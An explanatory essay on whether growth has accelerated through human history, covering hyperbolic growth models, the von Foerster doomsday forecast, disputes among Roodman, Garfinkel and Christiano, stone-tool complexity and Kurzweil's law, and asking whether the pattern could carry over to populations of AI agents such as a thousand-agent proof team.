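# Accelerating returns in human history, and whether they carry over to artificial populations

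## What it means for growth to accelerate

Accelerating returns is a pattern in which growth makes further growth faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the phrase for technology, but other researchers had already noticed the pattern in human population growth. About 300 million people lived on Earth 2,000 years ago, and that number took more than 1,600 years to double. According to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the population reached one billion in 1804, two billion in 1927 and four billion in 1974, so the doubling time fell from 123 years to 47.

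Several theories explain the speed-up by a feedback loop in which people have ideas, some of the ideas raise the food supply, and more food supports more people, who have more ideas. AI programs now also do a good deal of intellectual work, sometimes in large groups that share their results. Whether such groups would speed up as humanity did depends on what sped up in human history and what drove it.

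### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, when its percentage rate rises over time, which is called superexponential growth. In exponential growth the rate is constant, though the curve still gets steeper. Savings at 3 per cent interest, for example, gain more money each year than the year before, but they double about every 23 years, however large the balance. Doubling time is the handiest test, because it stays constant in exponential growth and shrinks in superexponential growth.

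One equation covers most of the cases. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it to study AI systems that help to build their successors, but it applies to anything that grows. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, r, measures how strongly A's present size affects its next gain. If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year whatever its size, and growth is linear. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the gain, so the percentage rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, so the percentage rate rises as A rises. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

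The effect on doubling times is simple: each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

| Growth exponent r | Kind of growth | Doubling times in years, if the first takes 1,000 | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 … | never |
| 0.5 | between linear and exponential | 1,000, 1,414, 2,000 … | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 … | never |
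| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 1,000, 933, 871 … | about 14,900 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 1,000, 500, 250 … | 2,000 |

An exponent of 1.1 looks harmless, and for the first few thousand years the result is hard to tell from an exponential. It still ends at infinity. Johansen and Sornette make the general point: the growth rate only has to rise with some positive power of size, however small, for the curve to blow up at a finite date. Weak feedback postpones the date without removing it. (Ord shows that equations of a different form allow growth in a narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic.)

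S-shaped growth needs one more term, for a ceiling K such as the largest population an island can feed. The standard logistic equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. The yearly gain is largest when A reaches half the ceiling, and from there the curve flattens. Someone with only the early data has little chance of knowing whether a ceiling exists, let alone how high it is.

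### A population that doubles ever faster

When r = 2, the percentage growth rate is proportional to size. The blogger Scott Alexander uses a version of this case in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). A world starts with 100 million people. The first doubling takes 1,000 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. For comparison, a second population starts at the same size and doubles every 1,000 years forever.

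| Year | Doubling time halves each time (millions) | Doubling time fixed at 1,000 years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1500 | 400 | 283 |
| 1750 | 800 | 336 |
| 1875 | 1,600 | 367 |
| 1937 | 3,200 | 383 |
| 1969 | 6,400 | 391 |
| 2000 | infinite | 400 |

The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on approaches 2,000 but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The population in year t is 100 million × 2,000/(2,000 − t). The graph of this formula is a hyperbola, which is why such growth is called hyperbolic. The growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until year 2000, so it is 0.05 per cent at the start, 1 per cent in 1900 and 10 per cent in 1990.

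What I would call the awkward feature of the example, if one had to live in it, is how late the difference shows.

In year 500, the accelerating population is the smaller of the two, at 133 million against 141 million. Estimates of ancient populations are far too imprecise to reveal this difference.

### Infinity as a sign of failure

Mathematicians call the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite a finite-time singularity. No population reaches one. In the example, the twentieth doubling would take less than 17 hours, far less than the nine months of a human pregnancy. Alexander points out that if a population can at most double in each generation, no amount of food or technology will make it grow faster than that. With generations of about 25 years, the example breaks down around 1969, well before the twentieth doubling, because the next doubling would have to take less than 16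 years.

In the best-known singularity of this kind, world population was to become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated the date in 1960 by fitting a hyperbola to world population, evidently with tongue in cheek. Population growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and the site puts the current rate at 0.9 per cent.

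A hyperbola can describe a long stretch of growth very well and still fail before the date at which it goes to infinity, much as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve. Johansen and Sornette read such a singularity as an idealisation that marks a coming change of regime, near which some neglected factor takes over. Ord takes a similar view.

The singularity gives no information about what comes afterwards, though. A plateau is one possibility, and a decline is another. In a 2020 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman added natural resources to a model of accelerating growth and let the economy use them up. Output rose sharply, then fell as resources plunged. Roodman hoped that the scenario was unrealistic, but it shows that a model can reproduce a long acceleration without predicting endless growth.

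### Which quantity accelerates

Writers on acceleration may mean growth in the number of people, total output, output per person, the performance of some technology, or the stock of known techniques. These quantities can behave very differently over the same period.

Total output equals population times output per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Suppose that growth in output per person accelerates from 1 to 2 per cent a year while population growth slows from 2 to 1 per cent. Total output still grows at about 3 per cent a year.

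For most of history the split ran another way. New insights about growing wheat or raising sheep mostly turned into more people, as Roodman describes, and hardly into richer ones. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. While incomes stay near subsistence, total output can accelerate along with population and the average person notices no improvement. In the last century or so families shrank in most of the world and living standards rose. It therefore matters that Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, defines the hypothesis of hyperbolic growth as a claim about total output, not output per person. (Garfinkel finds little support for it even so.)

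A chip whose speed doubles every two years improves very fast, but its growth is exponential and does not accelerate, because the growth rate stays constant. Even steady progress may require growing effort. Tom Davidson notes in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per head has grown only at a constant rate. The number of techniques can also rise sharply without affecting output if most of the new ones are useless or merely replace old ones.

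### Artificial populations

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools. An artificial population consists of many such agents that interact, can use each other's output, and either persist or are replaced.

Researchers have simulated simple populations of agents for decades. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that agents in the older simulations followed hand-written rules and exchanged abstract information. Yet Robert Axelrod found in 1986 that norms and cooperation can emerge among such agents, even when they are self-interested. Agents that run on language models start with extensive background knowledge and communicate in ordinary language, so they can pass arguments and methods to one another.

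A recent example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents assigned to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. One agent led the other 999. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, and submitted their proofs to a common repository, where an automatic grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

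An earlier team of a few dozen agents had taken 11 days to prove the same theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this team wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The larger team was about nine times faster, but its size may not be the reason, because it ran on a newer model and received 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. The comparison also shows why it is hard to choose a quantity to measure. The second proof is one-seventh as long as the first, so a count of lines would show a steep decline where most people would see progress.

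The thousand agents only just fit the definition of an artificial population. The researchers fixed the team's size in advance, and although the agents could build on each other's lemmas, nothing they proved made them more numerous or more capable. They also had a clear hierarchy. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), present agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers.

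### Continuing a curve and carrying over a mechanism

A forecaster can apply human history to an artificial population by extending a historical curve, or by trying to show that the mechanism behind the curve also operates among the agents. Roodman illustrates the difference with the coronavirus pandemic. One well-known American forecast took the hump-shaped course of the epidemics in Wuhan and Italy, fitted its early part to data from the United States and projected the rest. Critics objected that it did not model how the virus passed from person to person. Unlike a fitted curve, a transmission model can at least address what happens when people meet half as often.

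In *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), the researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double, from 1,000 years for the first doubling after 0 AD to about 20 years recently. Christiano extrapolates to a future in which the doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2 and then 1 year, a sequence that could start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Christiano concedes that this is speculative, but considers it less so than extending the last 40 years of slowing growth indefinitely.

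Working with totals has some merit. Johansen and Sornette compare it to predicting when a material under stress will break, where the combined sound of all its tiny cracks is a better guide than a close study of each one. But their argument is about using that combined sound to forecast the same piece of material. Christiano's curve describes the whole world economy. Even if it resumes its climb, it doesn't give the growth rate of a particular population of agents within that economy.

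Alexander argues that hyperbolic growth lasted as long as more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors. Then people began to have fewer children than their resources could support. Industry kept making tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything, and the acceleration stopped around 1960. If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers again, and Alexander expects hyperbolic growth to become possible once more, at least until another bottleneck appears. The argument may be wrong, but each step can be checked, and it offers a reason why the acceleration stopped when it did.

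Similar patterns of growth are poor evidence of a similar mechanism. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) criticises earlier works for claiming that the same process produced both the hyperbolic growth of world population and the quickening sequence of milestones in evolution and history. Biologists face a related problem when they apply results from animals to humans. *Models and mechanisms* points out that animals and humans differ in ways that affect the outcome, and that researchers have to judge whether an animal is a suitable model while they still know little about the human case. It proposes comparative process tracing, which means following a mechanism through its stages and comparing animals and humans at the stages where they are most likely to differ.

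The loop between people and ideas has three stages. More agents have to produce more ideas, the ideas have to bring in resources, and someone has to spend those resources on more or better agents. The Fermat team completed part of the first stage. In the human case, the last stage failed when richer families stopped having more children.

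## Population and output over twelve thousand years

If the loop between people and ideas has operated since the beginning of farming, growth should have accelerated through most of the last twelve thousand years, not only the last three hundred. Several researchers have looked for this acceleration in long series of population and output. The recent figures are based on censuses and national accounts, but the older ones are reconstructions, and much of the dispute is about how reliable they are.

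### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted their hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years, the latest for 1958. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they found a growth exponent r of about 2. Their curve gives the population at any time as roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. A hundred years before that date, it gives 1.8 billion people, which is close to the actual population. It gives 18 billion ten years before and 180 billion one year before.

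The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat" that would hold the population in check.

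Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses a World Bank estimate of 8.06 billion for the world population in the middle of 2023. If growth has continued at about 0.9 per cent a year, the population was about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026.

For three decades, though, the curve did well, and its main fault was that its estimates were too low. In 1974, when the population reached four billion, the curve gave 3.4 billion. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987. Willms finds the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, and a historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates the first signs of trouble to about 1993. By the middle of 2023, the curve had reached 53 billion.

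Population growth peaked in the 1960s, thirty years before the first signs that the total was falling behind the curve. Comparing growth rates explains the delay. In 1963, 63 years before the curve becomes infinite, keeping up with it required growth of 1/63, or 1.6 per cent, a year. The population was growing faster than that, at 2.3 per cent. After 1983, keeping up required more than 2.3 per cent, which was more than the world had managed even at its peak. The lead built up earlier hid the shortfall for another ten years. A total can therefore stay close to an accelerating curve long after the acceleration has ended.

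### Four phases of population growth

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. One hyperbola turned out not to fit the whole period, so the paper divides it into four phases. The first three follow an equation with two terms:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

In this model, the relative growth rate of a population N is 1/T + N/C, where T and C are constants. While the population is small, the constant term 1/T dominates and growth is close to exponential. Once the population is large, N/C dominates and growth is hyperbolic with r = 2.

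| Period | Growth | Details of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | close to exponential | doubling about every 1,940 years |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | faster than exponential | the rising part overtakes the fixed part in 1191; infinity in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | hyperbolic | new values of T and C; infinity in 2030 |
| since 2000 | slowing | a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

For the first phase, the paper's abstract gives T, the time in which the population grows by a factor of about 2.7, as 2,080 years, but the main text gives 2,800. Only the larger number agrees with the rest of the fit. The paper defines C as T times 390 million people and gives it as 1.09 trillion person-years, which makes T about 2,800. Yakovenko's abstract for a talk on the same work, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, gives T as roughly 3,000. The doubling time in the table is based on 2,800.

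The most important feature of the fit is the break between its second and third phases. The slow and fast curves cross in 1693, when the population was about 580 million. The growth rate there is 0.09 per cent a year on the slow curve and 0.39 per cent on the fast one. The equation does not produce this jump, so Yakovenko has to introduce it by changing the constants. The hyperbola of 1960 therefore describes only the last three of the twenty centuries to which von Foerster and colleagues fitted it.

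Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence of a cause, since any two quantities that rise along similar curves will be closely correlated. Garfinkel says in the discussion that follows *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that coal hardly mattered before the nineteenth century and so cannot explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800.

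For the slowdown, Yakovenko plots 1 divided by the population, a method that physicists use for quantities that shoot up towards infinity. On such a graph a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The points from 1800 to 2000 lie near a line that reaches zero in 2030, and after 2000 they bend away above it. To capture the bend, the paper changes the formula for the population to

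N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where t is the year. Centuries before 2030 the 32 makes almost no difference, and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. Close to 2030 it keeps the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so the population peaks instead of exploding.

Other forecasters put the peak much later. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with a new projection by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author, who expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056. The new projection fits Yakovenko's prediction that demographers would keep moving the peak closer to the present.

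The predicted peak in 2030 looks unlikely. According to the formula, growth should have slowed to 0.6 per cent a year by the middle of 2023 and to 0.3 per cent by November 2026. The real rate is about 0.9 per cent, and if the estimate of 8.3 billion is right, the population has already passed the formula's maximum. The predicted decline after the peak looks even less likely. Because the formula is symmetrical, the population would fall as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. In the fuller version of the equation, it eventually levels off at 443 million people, fewer than were alive in 1700. No data support this decline, since it has not begun. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two late, and considers such a delay tiny on the scale of human history.

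### World output with random shocks

In the essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman studied output instead of population, as a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B. In the notation used here, B is r − 1, so the hyperbola of von Foerster's group has B = 1. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value, growth accelerates more gently than at B = 1, and each doubling of output takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before.

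The equation also includes random shocks. In Roodman's model, a plague or the fall of an empire leaves the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, while a lucky century speeds up later growth. Ordinary curve-fitting treats such events as errors around the curve that have no effect on what follows. When Roodman ran the fitted model twenty times from the same start in 10,000 BCE, output exploded before 3000 BCE in one run and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others. The real history of output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs.

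Roodman's model fits the whole period well, but he had used the entire history to set its constants, so he added a harder test. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years many times, and found that actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the results. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and output in those years also fell above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the percentiles for different dates would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Roodman concluded from three very high percentiles in a row that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

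The four most recent results, all since 1990, are low. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion. On a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent and a singularity in 2047, the model's median date, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.6. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up, but output has fallen behind the accelerating curve too.

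These breaks are easy to miss on a graph. Roodman also plots output against the time remaining until 2047, on a scale that gives the 9,000 years before 1047 as much room as the 90 years from 1947 to 2037. On this scale, the points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from it. The line represents long-run growth fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether anything unusual happened in 1800, because a few centuries of fast growth take up so little of it.

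### Growth in steps

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern. He described two million years of world output as a succession of growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each with a roughly constant growth rate. In his account, growth accelerates only while one mode takes over from another.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units by farming and 1 unit by industry, and that farming output doubles every 1,000 years while industrial output doubles every 20. At first industry is too small to matter, and the whole economy grows by 0.07 per cent a year. After about 200 years industry has caught up with farming, and the growth rate is 1.8 per cent. Two centuries later the rate is 3.5 per cent, and it stays there. Someone who saw only the 400 years of the changeover could easily mistake them for part of a hyperbola.

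The real contrast is about as large. Yakovenko's fit gives a population doubling time of about 1,940 years in the first millennia of farming, while the most recent doubling of world output took 19 years. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for foragers. Paul Christiano guesses that growth before farming was slow but above zero, and considers the estimates for 100,000 to 10,000 years ago too noisy to use.

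Roodman objects that such a sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. In a hyperbolic model, the present size of the economy determines how fast it will grow next. In the sum, growth depends on the date. Every mode is present from the start, and the later ones take a long time to become visible. If the example is extended 2,000 years into the past, industry's share of output is less than one part in 10³⁰, which is too little to mean anything. Hanson's curve may still describe what happened, but it does not explain why a new mode begins, so it cannot be used to predict when one will.

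### Guesswork before 1500

All of these fits depend on figures for the ancient world. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines where such figures come from. The best-known series is from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which explains accelerating growth by the feedback loop between people and ideas. As far as Garfinkel could establish, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Output figures are not an independent check, because researchers largely derive early output from population.

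Errors in these numbers matter a great deal, because the case for acceleration before 1500 depends on comparing one slow rate with another. Take 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE and 580 million in 1693, as in Yakovenko's fit, and vary only the estimate for AD 1:

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time from 10,000 BCE to AD 1 | Doubling time from AD 1 to 1693 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 1,830 years | 1,100 years |
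| 250 million | 1,730 years | 1,390 years |
| 300 million | 1,650 years | 1,780 years |

Growth speeds up markedly if the population in AD 1 was 200 million, but slows down a little if it was 300 million. Christiano disagrees with Garfinkel on most other points but accepts that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 population is enough to change the result, and that the real error could easily be larger.

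Garfinkel also estimated B by running a regression on population data up to 1700. The confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with plain exponential growth, but 0.5 is at its edge, so they are nearly as compatible with the kind of acceleration Roodman finds for output. Only B = 1, the value in Kremer and in von Foerster's paper, is clearly outside the interval. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are poor.

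Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more of them. In several regions these counts show separate bursts of growth between 10,000 BCE and AD 1, which archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel reads the counts as weak evidence against a smooth hyperbola. Christiano doubts that they can track growth at all in a period when people were changing how they lived and what they made, since the same number of people might then leave more remains. The link to farming may also be circular, if archaeologists date the start of intensive farming by looking for when the population took off. Garfinkel does not rule this out, and gives a probability of about one third that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two patterns.

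Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. This claims only that the data are too poor to distinguish the two, and leaves open what growth looked like before the change. Garfinkel's best guess is that earlier growth was irregular and hard to describe, with a rough upper limit on how fast farming societies could grow.

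### One curve or one transition

Christiano agrees that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but still prefers continuous acceleration, partly because it is simpler. A hyperbola has only two or three adjustable numbers, while three exponentials have six, a starting size and a growth rate for each. A formula with twice as many adjustable numbers should fit better even if it is wrong, so a slightly better fit counts for little. Christiano adds that the idea of separate revolutions also comes from tradition about the distant past, which Garfinkel distrusts as a source of population figures.

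This argument is strong against Hanson's version but weaker against Garfinkel, who proposes no particular formula. It also loses some force because the hyperbolic fits that cover the whole period need several parameters themselves. Yakovenko's uses three for the slow curve, three for the fast one and one for the peak.

Christiano's second reason is the period since 1500, the only one with data that both sides more or less accept. Growth kept accelerating through much of it, as in a hyperbolic curve, instead of jumping once and then holding steady. Garfinkel replies that nobody should expect a clean jump in world totals, because industry reached different countries at different times, and a change that spreads over several centuries looks gradual in the total. Crops from the Americas, above all potatoes and maize, also raised Old World populations in this period, a chance event that growth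 equations don't include. The figures are also less reliable than they look. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15 per cent.

Christiano and Garfinkel disagree partly because they weigh time differently. Christiano thinks a substantial acceleration becomes likely every few doublings, so the five centuries after 1500, which contain many doublings, deserve as much weight as the 11,500 years before. Garfinkel's regressions weight every year equally, so the long early period of slow growth dominates the results. The data cannot show which weighting is right, because each follows from an assumption about what causes acceleration.

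Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), although any B above zero produces hyperbolic growth. Rejecting B = 1 therefore rules out only one speed of acceleration. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, but it provides no evidence for hyperbolic growth, because the data up to 1700 are also compatible with a B of zero. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from a series that runs to 2019 and includes the centuries in which everyone agrees that growth sped up.

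Roodman also objects that claiming a good fit settles nothing if the errors can be anything, because every curve then fits. A model can be tested only if it specifies how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely. Roodman deserves credit for a model that specifies both and can therefore be shown to fail, as it does in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Garfinkel has not stated the alternative precisely enough to be tested in the same way.

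Garfinkel relies more on comparisons between countries. Most of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came from Britain, while China, with something like thirty times as many people, made very little technical progress in the same period. That would be strange if population size alone set the pace of progress. South Korea has at times grown perhaps ten times as fast as the North, so institutions can hold growth down for decades and then allow it. Christiano answers that Europe was already far ahead by 1700 and that random variation could account for the rest. Several scholars of the period dispute that lead, at least over China.

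In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes argues that the totals might mislead both sides. Each improvement brings large gains at first, but the gains shrink as fewer producers are left to adopt it, as when tractors replaced ploughs on farms. Its effect on total output also depends on the size of the industry. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed the total, because nearly all output came from farming. Steady technical progress in an industry could therefore look like a sudden break once that industry has become large, and a run of unrelated improvements could look like one smooth curve.

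I would not need to settle any of this to trust the acceleration around industrialisation, and neither do the people in the dispute.

Even if only 150 million people were alive in AD 1, half the usual estimate, the population would have taken an average of almost 900 years to double between then and 1693. Between 1804 and 1927 it doubled in 123 years. No plausible error in the ancient estimates could explain this difference.

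A smooth trend across the whole twelve thousand years is not well supported. Before 1500, it depends on numbers that a modest correction can reverse. After 1700, the two most careful attempts to fit it both run into a break. Yakovenko has to change the constants, and Roodman's model underestimates output three times in a row. People and ideas may have been slowly reinforcing each other all along, but the totals for the farming era are too uncertain to show it.

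## The pace of technology and the effort behind it

Stone tools offer a way to follow the pace of technology itself without first estimating how many people were alive, which for the ancient world is mostly guesswork. The tools last, and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) have left them behind for 3.3 million years. From the scars on a tool and the chips around it, an archaeologist can often work out how its maker made it.

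### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, wanted to know when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. They measured a tool's complexity by the number of steps in making it. Each step, or procedural unit, is a distinct action, such as striking the stone with a hard hammer, turning it or grinding an edge. Paige and Perreault (2023) list the 33 possible units in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. They marked each unit as present or absent based on published descriptions of stone tools, using a codebook that defined what counted as evidence. The final sample had 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical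 boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*.

A long sequence of steps points to cumulative culture only if nobody could plausibly have reinvented it alone. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier doctoral thesis, explains the comparison cases. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire use two steps to crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo use six to make and maintain brush-tipped probes for catching termites. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, a knapper with no tool in mind chose at random where to strike each flake. Some of the resulting objects looked like handaxes, and the longest sequence had five steps.

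The oldest tools, from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, took two to four steps to make, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a range of four to seven steps for the next period, which ended about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the slow start. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between early African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the craft. Hominins kept it going, or kept reinventing it, for more than a million years while adding almost no steps.

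Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. Paige's earlier thesis put the threshold at 1.8 million years ago, when the first seven-step tools appear. The dates differ because they depend on how much more complex the tools must be than the comparison cases. Seven steps is only one more than a termite probe takes, whereas the later date marks when tools became significantly more complex than those cases.

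Complexity can rise without accelerating, so Paige tested for acceleration separately. Paige identified each time a site set a new record for the number of steps, added up the increases in every 100,000-year interval, and estimated when the pace changed, assuming it changed once. The estimate put the change between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago, with 90 per cent probability. However, 44 of the 56 sequences in the thesis are less than 770,000 years old, and archaeologists are more likely to find a record in a period from which they have more tools. Paige therefore repeated the estimate with the recent sites thinned out to match the old ones, and allowed for errors in dates and step counts. The estimated range then ran from the present to 3.39 million years ago, the entire span of the data. The most likely dates were still within the last million years, but this is weak evidence of a speed-up.

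The longest sequence in the thesis has 19 steps and belongs to a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. No later tool in the sample has a longer one, although the sample extends to Hawaiian adzes from the last few centuries. Technology as a whole kept advancing as people took up metal and later machines, but chipped stone had little room left to improve. The count also leaves out anything that rots. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes or nets might have shown cumulative culture earlier than stone does.

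### Kurzweil's law

The idea that one technology levels off while others carry on is central to the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) states the law for any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage produces more capable methods that help to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. A particular approach, or paradigm, delivers exponential growth "until the method exhausts its potential", and then a new paradigm takes over and growth continues.

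Only the extra resources produce acceleration in the sense used here. If yearly progress grows exponentially, so does the total, and its percentage growth rate stays constant. If the growth rate itself grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, such as A = e^(e^(ct)), which satisfies dA/dt = cA ln A. This falls in the narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The curve climbs extremely fast but never becomes infinite at a finite date, so Kurzweil's "Singularity" is not a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil also says that growth rates remain finite, though extraordinarily large.

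In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate. This figure counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, while continuous doubling gives closer to 15,000. However, there is no unit for technical progress in general. Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones, which get closer together in time towards the present, and on measurements of particular technologies, especially computers.

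### Lists of milestones

The milestone lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. He had collected 14 lists of turning points in the history of the universe, and in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he explains how weak they were. One list arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses. Both relied heavily on the other 12. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil added an average of 13 of the lists as a fifteenth and, by Modis's account, presented all 15 as independent sources.

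The choice of events is also a problem. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis prints a merged list that runs from the Big Bang to the internet. Four consecutive entries, from 55 million to 5 million years ago, include the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutan, and the split between chimpanzees and humans. These are milestones in a history that leads to humans, and a history of another group, such as beetles, would have different ones.

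Even an impartial list-maker knows more about recent events than about old ones. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that the chance of a list-maker including one is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the gaps between events will shrink towards the present. In Modis's merged list, which runs from the Big Bang to the first cities, each event is on average slightly less than half as old as the one before. Either real acceleration or list-makers' greater knowledge of recent events would produce this pattern.

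A better test is what happens after someone has drawn up the list. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that an exponential trend predicted new milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. An S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. But Modis again decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who considers large language models as important as the printing press would say that one has arrived, a few years late.

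According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises a count of "outstanding contributions" in eleven academic fields. The count unsurprisingly began to climb with the scientific revolution, but a rising number of contributions does not show that technology became more complex.

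Modis's own alternative is hardly better founded. Kurzweil placed the present near the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis rightly objects that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the graph. But Modis then uses the knee to estimate how much growth remains. Modis places it at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling for world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, and infers that growth after it should be less than a factor of 100. For population alone, the figure drops from 28 per cent to 8 per cent if the explosion is dated to the 17th century instead of 1950.

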